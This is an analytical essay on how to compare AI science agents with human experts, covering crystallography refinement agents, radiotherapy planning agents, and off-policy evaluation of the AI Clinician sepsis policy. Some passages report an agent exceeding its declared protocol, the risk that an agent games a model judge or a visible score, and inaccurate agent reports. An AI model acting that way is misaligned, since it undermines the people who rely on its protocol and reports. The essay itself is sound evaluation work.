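None of this shows that ATune is as good as expert C, because the raters never compared the two. Q-Align scored ATune's edits above the expert's, but automatic scores can differ from people's preferences. On FiveK, eight of nine scoring models rated ATune's edits above NeurOP's, while people gave ATune slightly under half the votes. The scoring models tend to reward sharpness. Among the third of pairs where ATune's edit was sharpest relative to Opus's, a majority of the scoring models favoured ATune in 76.5% of pairs, but people gave it 45.4% of their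 votes.

People are also an imperfect reference, because they disagree with each other. One rater agreed with the majority of the others on 67.3% of pairs, and Q-Align agreed with the majority on 64.0%. A scorer that agreed with people 90% of the time on these photographs would agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

### Behavior-Outcome Freedom

These examples leave a developer wanting to know in advance whether differences in behaviour matter for a given task. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, propose a way to measure this, which they call Behavior-Outcome Freedom, or F. They run an agent several times on the same problem. For every pair of runs, they measure how differently the agent behaved (U) and how far apart the scores were (V). Then

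F = 1 − ρ(U, V)

where ρ is the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values and lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose three runs use a setting of 1, 2 and 4, and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Pairs of runs with larger gaps in the setting also have larger gaps in the score, so ρ is 1 and F is 0. If the scores are instead 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the gap in the score shrinks as the gap in the setting grows, so ρ is −1 and F is 2. When F is near 1, we can infer little about the difference in results from the size of the difference in behaviour.

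Xu and colleagues studied which parts of a complex workflow to pass on to a single agent. The workflows were published systems in which several modules or agents divide up a data-science task. The researchers always kept the tools and factual knowledge but varied the guidance about procedure: which step comes first, which method to choose when, and when to stop. This is close to asking whether an agent should follow an expert's way of working, although the "expert" here is software.

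In causal estimation, where an agent has to work out from data how much one thing affects another, changing only the scoring rule changed the results substantially. Xu and colleagues computed F from the same 60 pairs of runs under two rules. F was 0.10 when the agent was scored on choosing the right statistical method and 1.03 when it was scored on getting close to the right number. On textbook problems, adding the procedural guidance raised the agent's normalised score by 19.6 points under the first rule and lowered it by 10.3 under the second.

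Part of the contrast results from how the researchers measured behaviour. They described each run's behaviour by the method it chose, so it necessarily tracked a score for choosing the right method. When they repeated the calculation on records of the agent's work with the final answer and the chosen method removed, the values were 0.55 and 1.12, so the gap was smaller but still present.

The full test covered 11 datasets in four kinds of work: writing database queries, estimating causal effects, finding causal structure, and constructing inputs for predictive models. Some datasets had several scoring rules, so there were 16 comparisons of agents with and without the procedural guidance. The benefit of the guidance fell as F rose (correlation −0.80), and a single cut-off value of F separated every case where the guidance helped from every case where it hurt.

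Xu and colleagues then chose the cut-off using three kinds of work and applied it to the fourth. On average, the resulting agents gained 31.2 normalised points over an agent with no guidance, tools or knowledge from the workflow. Always including the procedure gave a gain of 21.8 points, and always leaving it out gave 21.9.

The sixteen comparisons are few and not independent, because several share a dataset. The cut-off also ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 depending on which kind of work was left out, so a developer with an F of 0.55 would not know whether they were above or below it.

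F also needs an objective score, and it is undefined if all the runs score the same. Its value depends on the agent, the scoring rule and how differences in behaviour are measured. It doesn't show whether a particular expert's procedure is good. A low F means only that the choice of procedure matters, so a bad procedure does more harm.

Before comparing settings, a developer could calculate F as a cheap preliminary check. In the causal estimation work, six runs on each of six problems cost $6.12. If F is close to 0, a large difference from a good expert's settings deserves attention, but if it is close to 1, the developer should look at the results instead. Xu and colleagues did not test this use, and a human expert's work may well behave differently from a software workflow. The check is also limited by its measure of distance. With the coupled settings, raw distance would hide a relationship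 between settings and results that a measure based on H would reveal.

### When to compare settings anyway

For some settings, agreement with the prescribed value is the requirement, and a good result doesn't excuse a departure.

For example, a wrong drug dose may cause harm that is rare or slow to appear, so good results are weak evidence that the dose was right. If an excessive dose injures one patient in a hundred, there is a 74% chance that thirty patients in a row will be unharmed. Comparing the dose with the prescribed one reveals the mistake before anybody takes the drug. The comparison is also very good at catching slips such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong unit, because they produce differences far larger than any disagreement between experts.

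Checking whether an agent respects a safety limit requires comparing its settings with the limit rather than with the expert's settings. Suppose the expert uses 5 volts on a device with a maximum of 6. An agent that chooses 2 volts differs from the expert by 3 volts but stays within the limit, while one that chooses 6.5 differs by only 1.5 volts and may destroy the device. An average difference over many steps is especially misleading, because a single breach barely changes the average when a thousand other steps closely match the expert's.

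Prescribed protocols are different because other people rely on everyone using the same settings. If five laboratories measure samples at an agreed temperature and an agent at one of them picks a slightly better temperature, its measurement becomes more accurate but harder to compare with the others. Keeping the results comparable is part of the step's purpose, even if nobody wrote that down.

Comparing settings also helps when the developer intended the agent to copy the expert's settings, because differences in familiar situations can reveal a training fault before any results are available. Where the expert's exact value is partly noise, it may be enough to check whether the agent moved the setting in the same direction as the expert did, or to use a similarly coarse test.

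In all these cases, the tolerance should depend on the reason for the comparison. A protocol may allow a difference of half a degree because the instruments are no more precise than that, and a 5% difference in dose may be acceptable because the drug's effect barely changes within that range. Without such a reason, the spread between experts working on the same case is a sensible starting point, if someone has measured it.

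## Comparing the agent's results with the expert's

When nobody depends on the exact settings, a developer can ignore them and compare the agent's results with the expert's. This gives the agent credit for achieving a step's purpose in a different way. The comparison can still mislead, because a score may omit something the expert cares about, and a short test may miss a fault that appears once in fifty cases.

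### A fair comparison

The agent and the expert should start from the same inputs. If the expert knew how the sample was prepared and the agent had only the diffraction pattern, the agent may do worse because it lacks information, even if its judgement is good.

The developer should also use several measures, because an agent can improve one at the expense of another. Ideally, the developer hides at least one of them from the agent while it works. An agent that can see its score will keep trying to improve it, whereas the expert may stop once the work is good enough, so that score alone will make the agent look better than it is compared with the expert.

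People who judge the results should not know which ones are the agent's. The agent should attempt each case several times, because a language model may take a different route each time and its results can vary even with identical settings. Before seeing any results, the developer should decide how much worse than the expert the agent is allowed to perform.

### Non-inferiority

Developers often claim that an agent is as good as an expert because a test found no significant difference between them. This is weak evidence, because a small study will rarely find a significant difference even if the agent is considerably worse. In a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to compare a new treatment with an established one, developers would instead assume that the agent is unacceptably worse and check whether the data rule this out.

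For each case, let *d* be the agent's error minus the expert's. Let Δ be the margin, the largest average shortfall that the developer would accept. The agent passes if

upper confidence limit for the average of d < Δ

Suppose the agent's error is on average 0.5 units larger than the expert's over 20 cases, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√20, or about 0.45, and the 95% upper limit is 0.5 + 1.73 × 0.45, or about 1.3. If the margin is 1, the agent fails because the upper limit exceeds it. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, which a developer might mistake for evidence that the two are comparable.

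With the same average and spread over 80 cases, the upper limit falls to about 0.9 and the agent passes. The agent would now also be significantly worse than the expert on the ordinary test. Both results can be true because the agent is worse by an amount the developer accepts.

The margin should depend on what people will do with the result. A developer who set the margin after seeing the 20 cases could choose 1.5 and pass the same agent.

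### No failures in thirty runs

An average can also hide a rare disaster, so the developer needs to count failures separately. Suppose an agent completes 30 independent runs without failing. The highest failure rate *p* that would still produce this record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. For *n* clean runs, the highest compatible failure rate is about 3/*n*.

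| Record | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No failures in 30 runs | 9.5% |
| One failure in 30 runs | 15% |
| No failures in 100 runs | 3.0% |
| No failures in 300 runs | 1.0% |

If the expert fails in 2% of cases and the developer would accept 5% from the agent, the agent needs 59 runs without a failure.

The runs must also be independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Thirty runs on one easy sample are almost no evidence of how the agent will perform on a difficult one. In *RadOncGym*, Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a radiotherapy agent on 600 problems. Because the problems came from only 60 patients, they calculated their uncertainties by patient.

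### Rongzai and two specialists

Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. Rongzai, the neutron-refinement agent that Li and colleagues built, is a useful example because two human specialists refined the same five samples. The measure was the weighted profile R-factor:

Rwp = √( Σ w (y_measured − y_computed)² / Σ w y_measured² )

The numerator is χ², which the refinement software minimises. The denominator depends only on the data, so when everyone refines the same pattern with the same weights, the closest fit has the lowest Rwp.

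Comparing Rwp between patterns is much less safe. The weights are roughly 1/y, so even a perfect model has an Rwp of about 1/√(average count). That is about 10% for a pattern with 100 counts per point and 1% for one with 10,000.

Li and colleagues ran the agent with four language models, without human help during the refinements. The table gives the final Rwp in per cent.

| Refined by | Silicon | Lanthanum hexaboride | Zeolite | Lithium-ion cathode | Sodium-ion cathode |
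|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist I | 2.94 | 2.09 | 4.42 | 5.40 | 9.00 |
| Specialist II | 3.53 | 2.70 | 4.80 | 5.70 | 9.31 |
| Agent with GPT-5 | 3.37 | 2.86 | 2.91 | 5.36 | 7.60 |
| Agent with MiniMax-m2.7 | 4.18 | 2.65 | 2.88 | 5.06 | 7.85 |
| Agent with ScienceOne | 3.69 | 3.71 | 2.97 | 5.60 | 7.98 |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 18.26 | 7.15 | 7.34 | 5.74 | 8.64 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agent is comparable to an experienced specialist and sometimes better. They compare the specialists with the best of the four models on each sample, which normally favours the agent. Here it makes little difference to the agent's number of wins, because GPT-5 alone and MiniMax alone each beat both specialists on the same three samples.

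Three wins out of five is weak evidence that the agent is better, though. If the agent and a specialist were evenly matched, the agent would still win at least three out of five half the time. *AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2026) counts 20 runs in the Rongzai study, one for each model and sample. Li and colleagues also published a log of GPT-5 refining lanthanum hexaboride that ends at 2.78%, but their table lists 2.86%. If these are separate runs, they differ by twice the 0.04 points by which GPT-5 beat Specialist I on the lithium-ion cathode.

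The human baseline is uncertain too. Specialist I provided most of the expert knowledge in the agent's prompt. Li and colleagues describe Specialist II as having "extensive experience" in one place and "limited experience" in another. Both specialists started from raw data, but the agent's software cleans anomalous values. If this cleaning removed points that were hard to fit, it would have lowered Rwp without improving the crystal structure.

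GPT-4.1 had the same expert knowledge as the other models but was the worst of the four on every sample. On silicon its Rwp was 18.26%, compared with 2.94% for Specialist I. Because χ² grows with the square of Rwp, its χ² was roughly 39 times as high. Putting expertise into a prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Li and colleagues report no runs without the specialist's knowledge, so we can't tell from the table how much that knowledge helped the better models.

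The agent was also no faster than Specialist I, the better specialist. Running on GPT-5 or MiniMax, it took 16 to 34 minutes per sample, while Specialist I took 10 to 27 and Specialist II took 31 to 114.

### What a lower Rwp can hide

On the sodium-ion cathode, the agent reached an Rwp of 7.60%, against 9.00% for Specialist I. In one region of the plots, however, Li and colleagues found that some of the agent's computed peaks were slightly out of place and that the specialist's matched the data better. They call the agent's fit acceptable and say its Rwp is clearly better. But peak positions depend on the unit cell, which is one of the things crystallographers use refinement to find, so the agent's unit cell may be less accurate despite the closer overall fit.

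Freeing more quantities in the model can also lower Rwp. If the software finds the best fit, freeing another quantity cannot make that fit worse, because the software could leave the quantity at its previous value. A fair comparison would therefore include the number of quantities the agent and the expert each freed, and a check of whether their unit cells and atomic positions agree within their uncertainties.

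At one point in the agent's log, Rwp fell from 5.16% to 4.84%, but a value describing the peak shape, alpha, had risen to about 1,680 and another had become negative. The agent rejected this fit as physically unreasonable. Later it repeatedly mentioned a target of 3%, and it stopped after a step that freed alpha again and took Rwp from 3.12% to 2.78%. Alpha ended at 9.41, although the agent had earlier described 0.674 as stable. Other quantities had changed in the meantime, so the new value could be right, but Rwp cannot be used to determine whether it is.

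The final report also gave a correlation of more than 99% between the scale factor and the absorption correction. The agent judged this harmless because the values were stable. Wu and Sun's AutoXRD has a rule that rejects any structured refinement step that leaves a correlation above 0.98. Its agent must also predict the effect of such a step before taking it. For example, if it proposes to correct a constant offset in the peak positions, it must predict how much the offset will shrink. A lower Rwp does not justify the step if the offset remains.

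Other developers have put similar safeguards into their scoring. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) gives an agent no credit for a good fit to the wrong phase, meaning the wrong crystalline substance. In *Verifiable pXRD* (2026), the instructions for a model that judges crystal structures allow it to reject any structure with overlapping atoms or impossible bonds, however well it fits. Rongzai was at less risk of fitting the wrong phase because Li and colleagues gave it known structures.

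### AgentBuild and its rubric

*Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (Shin, Bridges and colleagues, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that Rwp can mislead in both directions. It can be low even when the plot shows a visible mismatch between the fit and the data, and a physically correct fit can have a higher Rwp than a wrong one. For example, a weak peak from an impurity covers few data points, so missing it has little effect on Rwp, but the fit then leaves out a substance in the sample. Shin and colleagues say that expert crystallographers therefore treat the plot as the gold standard.

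In their method, AgentBuild, a scientist writes a rubric, chooses samples ranging from easy to hard with a reference report for each, and collects suitable procedures. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes and repeatedly revises an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent operates GSAS-II, the refinement program that Rongzai also uses, and can view and zoom in on plots of its fit.

The rubric has six criteria for the output and five for the trajectory.

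| Part | Criterion | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Phase identity | The right phases, with no false ones |
| Output | Quantities | Phase fractions within a tolerance |
| Output | Fit indices | Rwp and similar figures are present and plausible |
| Output | Chemistry | The structure and refined effects are plausible |
| Output | Uncertainty | The report gives limits, alternatives and confidence |
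| Output | Report | All the required parts, including a reading of the plot |
| Trajectory | Order | Background before peak shapes and atoms |
| Trajectory | Tool use | Choices suit the data and the protocol |
| Trajectory | Recovery | The agent notices and repairs a diverging fit |
| Trajectory | Efficiency | No redundant or circular steps |
| Trajectory | Visual feedback | The agent inspects plots and acts on them |

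Code checks the first three output criteria, and Opus 4.7 judges the rest. A version of the agent passes only if it meets every pass mark on every current sample in the same round. Shin and colleagues set this rule in advance, and they add a harder sample only after the agent passes.

The series began with two samples from GSAS-II tutorials, lead sulfate and fluorapatite. The harder cases were scans of a single powder, a lithium conductor known as LLZO, with different measuring times. A short scan is noisy, so the agent should free only a few quantities, but it can free more when a longer scan provides more information.

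In the seventh round, the agent passed on both tutorial samples and on two LLZO scans, one lasting about a minute and the other 30 minutes. This triggered the addition of a 4-hour scan. In the next two rounds, the agent passed on the same four samples but failed on the new one. Its fit was plausible, with an Rwp of 5.78%, but the agent had freed groups of peak-shape and atomic parameters that the protocol did not allow. Shin and colleagues count this as a failure to stay within the workflow's scope.

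According to the paper, the 4-hour scan can reveal a weak impurity and justify a broader refinement, so the agent used more freedom on the sample that could best support it. The test was also meant to show whether the agent would do so within the declared protocol, and it did not. This failure is a real fault if other people rely on the protocol. Otherwise, the agent may have made a reasonable choice that the rubric did not allow for.

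The criterion for order has a similar weakness. It requires the background to come before peak shapes and atoms, but Rongzai followed a specialist's rule that the background comes last. Rongzai would presumably lose marks on this criterion even when its results were excellent. Scoring the trajectory can reveal faults that Rwp misses, but it partly measures agreement with one laboratory's habits.

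For Rongzai, the table shows that the agent can fit a curve about as closely as a specialist when it has a good model, but not that its structures are as good. The misplaced peaks are a reason to doubt one of the agent's three wins. Crystallographers could settle much of this by judging unlabelled pairs of plots and structures.

### A model as the judge

AgentBuild's claim depends on whether its judge is right. The same model, Opus 4.7, judges the agent and revises it in response to those verdicts. If Opus 4.7 tends to miss a certain kind of misfit in a plot, it will neither mark the agent down for that misfit nor revise the agent to avoid it. The agent could then pass more often without getting any better at refinement. Shin and colleagues leave agents' exploitation of the rubric to future work.

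Reading plots is a plausible weak point. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) reports that the language model in guillemot, another refinement agent, occasionally misread plots of its fits. However, Wu and Sun tested ten models on diffraction tasks and found that they were best at assessing a refinement's history and deciding whether to accept a result, and considerably weaker at choosing the next action. A model may therefore be better at judging refinements than at carrying them out, but this finding does not replace checking AgentBuild's judge against people.

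The agent was tested on three LLZO scans that it had not trained on. It passed on the 3-minute and one-hour scans but failed on the 10-minute scan. There, the scoring code gave it the lowest marks for phases, quantities and fit indices, while the model used as a judge gave it full marks for chemistry, uncertainty and the report. Shin and colleagues attribute the low marks to a report that the code could not read properly. They may well be right, but a pass rule is fixed beforehand so that failures are not explained away afterwards, and this explanation favours the judge that gave the higher marks.

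They also completed only one construction run. That run shows that the method can produce an agent that satisfies its judge on several scans of one material, but a second run might have stopped earlier or gone further.

### Radiotherapy plans

Settings and results are unusually easy to separate in radiotherapy. A planner gives the software dose objectives for the tumour and each nearby organ, and the software searches for beam intensities that come close to meeting them. The planner then checks the resulting doses and adjusts the objectives. The dose, measured in grays (Gy), is what matters to the patient, and a planner may use quite different objectives to achieve it.

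In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on GPT-4.1 plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. The agent used the same planning software, tumour and organ outlines, and prescriptions as the original clinical plans, which certified planners had made by hand and the treating oncologists had approved. It had no access to earlier plans.

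In one version, the agent received notes on how the software behaves, such as the usual range of each setting and how changing it affects the dose. The notes included a rule that planners learn from experience, which is that a planner who wants 26 Gy has to ask for less. This is because the software penalises the square of the excess over an objective, so its push to reduce the dose disappears as the dose reaches the objective.

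The table gives average doses in Gy.

| Measure | Clinical plans | Agent with notes | Agent without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, maximum | 76.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Brainstem, maximum | 22.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Spinal cord and margin, maximum | 44.9 | 44.5 | 48.9 |
| Jawbone, maximum | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Left parotid gland, median | 22.7 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| Right parotid gland, median | 22.5 | 20.5 | 24.9 |
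| Mouth, median | 36.1 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Larynx, median | 33.2 | 29.4 | 36.2 |
| Pharynx, median | 47.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 |

With the notes, the agent's plans gave every organ except the brainstem a lower average dose than the clinical plans did. Without them, the agent did worse than the clinical plans on everything but the jawbone, even though the highest dose anywhere in its plans was slightly lower. The comparison used the same model with and without the notes, so it is much better evidence that the supplied knowledge helped than anything in the Rongzai study.

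The version without notes also scored well on the conformity index, which divides the volume that receives the prescribed dose by the volume of the target. The index for the high-dose target was 1.39 in the clinical plans, 1.18 with notes and 1.17 without. A perfect plan would have an index of 1, but so would a plan that missed part of the tumour and irradiated an equal volume beside it, because the index compares only the sizes of the two volumes. Yang and colleagues attribute the apparent gains without notes to inadequate protection of organs.

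### What the doses leave out

Averages across patients hide breaches in individual cases. In Yang and colleagues' example, the limit for the spinal cord and its margin was 45 Gy. The average was 44.9 Gy for the clinical plans and 44.5 Gy for the agent with notes, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.5 Gy, so some plans in each group must have exceeded the limit. A count of breaches would be more useful for judging safety, although even zero breaches in 20 patients would be compatible with a true breach rate of about 14%.

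A dose table also omits the reasons for a trade-off. When a parotid gland overlapped the target substantially, physicians sometimes asked planners only to "minimize" its dose, and the planners gave priority to other organs. The agent kept trying to spare the gland. Some of the agent's advantage on the parotids may therefore come from reversing the planner's deliberate choice, and only someone who knew the patient could say whether this was an improvement.

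Two plans with the same median dose can have very different hot spots within an organ. None of these measures shows whether the treatment controlled the cancer or what side effects it caused. Yang and colleagues call the plans "clinically comparable", but they don't report that physicians reviewed the agent's plans, and they set no limit on how much worse a dose could be and still count as comparable.

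Miao and colleagues give an example of how far written criteria can be from an expert's aims. Their agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted 12 weights that balance a plan's goals. The researchers then checked each plan against ten dose criteria.

| Plans | Individual criteria met | Plans that met all their criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 73.7% | 15.0% |
| Software with all weights equal | 77.9% | 13.0% |
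| Agent | 82.0% | 20.5% |

Untuned software met more of the individual criteria than the experts did, more plausibly because the experts were pursuing goals that the ten criteria do not cover than because they were worse planners. The agent saw its performance on these criteria while it worked, and the system used them to select its final plan, so the comparison favours the agent for the same reason that Rwp favours Rongzai. Miao and colleagues note that their research setup omits several stages of clinical work, including quality assurance, and they do not claim a benefit for patients.

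### Good results from poor reasoning

Measuring an agent's result, even accurately, gives little information about how the agent reached it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating molecules, while others required the agent to infer something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two kinds of control software.

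Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the agent's hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief in a sample of the runs, and linked the steps that depended on each other. In 68% of these runs, the agent gathered evidence and did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7%. People also labelled 25 of the runs, and their labels matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's.

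Agents sometimes succeeded despite ignoring evidence. They ignored it most often in tasks with a known procedure (82% of traces), where the best agents came close to full marks. They ignored it less often in tasks that required inference (60% of traces), but even the best agents scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two of these tasks. A standard procedure usually works even if the agent ignores some intermediate results. When the agent has to discover the answer, it may ignore the result that rules out its hypothesis.

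On the harder tasks of identifying ions and working out molecular structures, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. For comparison, an agent with a 55% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that evaluating outcomes cannot detect these failures of reasoning. This seems too strong, because their own repeated trials revealed the unreliability without anyone reading a trace. The trials could not reveal its cause, however. The rates may differ for newer models. The same counts for human scientists would also help, since they surely leave some results unused too.

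A poor process should count against an agent when it is likely to cause failures that the test was unlikely to include. Suppose an agent never checks for an impurity, and one sample in 20 contains enough of it to matter. The agent has a 21% chance of handling 30 random samples without a failure. A reviewer who reads the traces can notice the missing check long before it shows up in the results. The developer can then confirm the problem by testing the agent on samples known to contain the impurity.

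The accuracy of the agent's report should also count when people cannot fully check the result. A crystallographer may accept a structure partly because the agent reported that it had considered an alternative and ruled it out. If the agent never tested that alternative, the crystallographer has less reason to believe the structure, even if it later turns out to be correct.

By contrast, an untidy process should matter little when the result is easy to verify and the agent has repeatedly succeeded on cases like those it will face. For example, if an agent writes a program in an odd order but the program passes thorough tests, the order is mostly a matter of taste.

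The 4-hour scan in AgentBuild falls between these cases, because a crystal structure is harder to verify than a program. Shin and colleagues could measure the same powder for another four hours and have the agent refine both scans with the extra quantities free to vary. If the atomic positions differed by much more than their uncertainties, the agent probably freed more quantities than the data could support. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a wrong model can produce the same error in both refinements.

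## Judging actions that nobody carried out

A crystallographer can refine the same diffraction pattern with the agent's choices and then with the expert's, and compare the results, but a doctor can't treat the same patient twice. The hospital's record shows only what happened after the dose the doctor gave, so if an agent would have given a different dose, nobody knows what would have followed. The performance difference lemma doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the advantage of the agent's action, which nobody has observed either.

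Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy to estimate how well another would do. It works reasonably well when the two policies mostly agree, though developers need it least in those cases.

### Importance weights

Take a single decision. Suppose that for patients in a certain condition, doctors choose treatment A 80% of the time and treatment B 20% of the time, while the agent would always choose B. Of 100 such patients, 20 received B, and 15 of those survived. Importance sampling gives each patient a weight:

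w = (chance that the agent would choose the recorded action) / (chance that the doctor would)

Patients who received A get a weight of 0. The 20 who received B each get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so together they represent all 100 patients. Fifteen of those 20 survived, so the estimated survival rate under the agent is 15 × 5 / 100, or 75%.

For a series of decisions, the ratios multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general form for *N* records with total rewards Rᵢ:

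estimate = (1/N) Σ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_E(aₜ|sₜ)

The method assumes that experts sometimes took the agent's action in the same situation. If no doctor ever gave B, there are no patients to reweight. It also assumes that the record includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors gave B mainly to patients who looked stronger, and nobody wrote down how they looked, 75% is too high. No statistical test on the records can confirm this second assumption, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, calls it "rarely true".

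### How few records match

If the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, a single mismatch reduces the weight of the whole record to zero. Suppose the agent and the expert agree at each step with probability 0.8, independently of the other steps. The share of ten-step records that match throughout is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. For twenty steps, it is about 1%. Each ten-step record that survives has a weight of (1/0.8)¹⁰, or about 9.3, so one unlucky patient moves the estimate as much as nine would in an ordinary average.

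The records that match a policy at every step also tend to be unusually short, because a short record has fewer chances to contain a mismatch. Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned policy for treating sepsis on the records of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had received the treatment the policy would have chosen at every step. Those patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the records of only 167 patients at every step.

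With so few matches, the basic estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. Developers can also evaluate a policy that spreads its probability over several good actions, so that more records contribute to the estimate.

### Adding a model

To make a model-based estimate, the developer uses every record to fit a model of what usually follows each action in each situation, then simulates the agent's policy. The estimate is less noisy, but the model's predictions have little data behind them wherever experts rarely took the agent's action. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that learned values tend to be too high for actions missing from the data, even when the data come from an optimal policy. An agent that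 picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick these overvalued actions.

The sepsis data show how bad this can get. Survival scored 100 points and death scored −100, with later rewards discounted. On this scale, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would have been worth about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, higher than if every patient had survived.

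Doubly robust estimates combine the two approaches. They start from the model's prediction and correct it with the weighted errors on patients who did receive the agent's action. For a single decision in which the agent would choose *b*,

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ Q̂(sᵢ, b) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

where Q̂ is the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts 90% survival under treatment B. It expects 18 of the 20 patients to survive, but 15 did, so the correction is 5 × (15 − 18)/100, or −15 points, and the estimate is again 75%. On average the answer is right if either the model or the weights are right. With little overlap, however, the correction depends on a handful of patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that their doubly robust estimate inherited the model's optimism, and that the learned policy's apparent lead over the doctors vanished when they used an estimator without a model.

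A developer who suspects hidden influences can calculate how low a new policy's value might be if the record were misleading by a given amount. In a simulated sepsis test, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) allowed the probability of each next state to be wrong by a chosen factor. The new policy's estimated worst-case value fell from 0.53 with no allowance for error to 0.34 with a factor of four. An estimate that used only weights rose from 0.39 to 0.53 when the factor went from one to two. That rise must be noise, because allowing for larger errors can't raise the worst-case value.

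### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over such estimates began in 2018 with *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, in which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a system that recommends treatment doses. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain and practice varies widely.

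The researchers used 17,083 intensive care admissions at one hospital. They divided each patient's record into four-hour periods, grouped patients' conditions into 750 states, and grouped the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions. They then computed the action with the best expected outcome in each state.

On 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, the estimated value of the AI Clinician's policy was 84.5 and that of the doctors' was 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. The AI Clinician would have given less fluid on average than the doctors did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses it recommended, and rose as doses went further above or below them.

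That last result does not show that the recommended doses were better, because it could occur even if they were worse. Suppose doctors give a low dose to mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die, and a high dose to severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. An agent that recommended the low dose for everyone would agree with the doctors only on the mild cases. The death rate would be 10% where the two agreed and 40% where they differed, even if the high dose had halved deaths among the severely ill.

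Gottesman and colleagues had demonstrated this problem on real data a few months earlier, with a similar sepsis policy. (Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski and Celi, were co-authors.) They plotted deaths against the gap between given and recommended doses for the learned policy, a random policy, and a policy of never treating anyone. All the curves had the same U shape, and for vasopressors the three policies' curves were indistinguishable.

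They also found that the learned policy was unstable. When they sorted the same patients into 100 groups from a different random start and retrained, the new policy agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. Many of the learned policy's departures from the doctors' choices may therefore have come from the sorting and had little to do with sepsis.

### The objections and the reply

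Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that, oddly, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the AI Clinician paper's 500 candidate models. They argued that the evaluation gives almost no weight to cases where the AI Clinician would have acted significantly differently. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against an agent that would have treated the patient differently.

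Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients, using one-hour periods. In one patient, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their agent recommended no treatment.

The original team, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explained that the estimate for giving no drugs can't be compared with the others because it includes only patients who received none, and those patients were the healthiest. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it had not simply learned to avoid treatment. They also objected, fairly, I think, that one patient's chart from a different model trained on different data could not show how their model behaved.

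The AI Clinician could also recommend only actions that doctors took reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That gives some overlap for a single decision, but if doctors matched the agent 5% of the time at each of three steps, only one record in 8,000 would match at all three.

In another check, they used their model to simulate patients receiving the doctors' treatments. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This match is evidence that the model can reproduce the record, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of the AI Clinician's doses.

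The reply answers the charge that the AI Clinician just withholds treatment, but it does not make the estimate reliable. It concedes the central point: "When the two policies differ, little inference can be drawn". It also says that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing on new patients.

### Testing since 2018

Some of that testing has happened. Veeva's copy of the trial registration, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes an earlier study in which off-duty intensive-care doctors saw the system's output on recent patients. The next study was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four units. Another copy, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a target of 64 patients and a completion date of June 2023, but it was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as "unknown".

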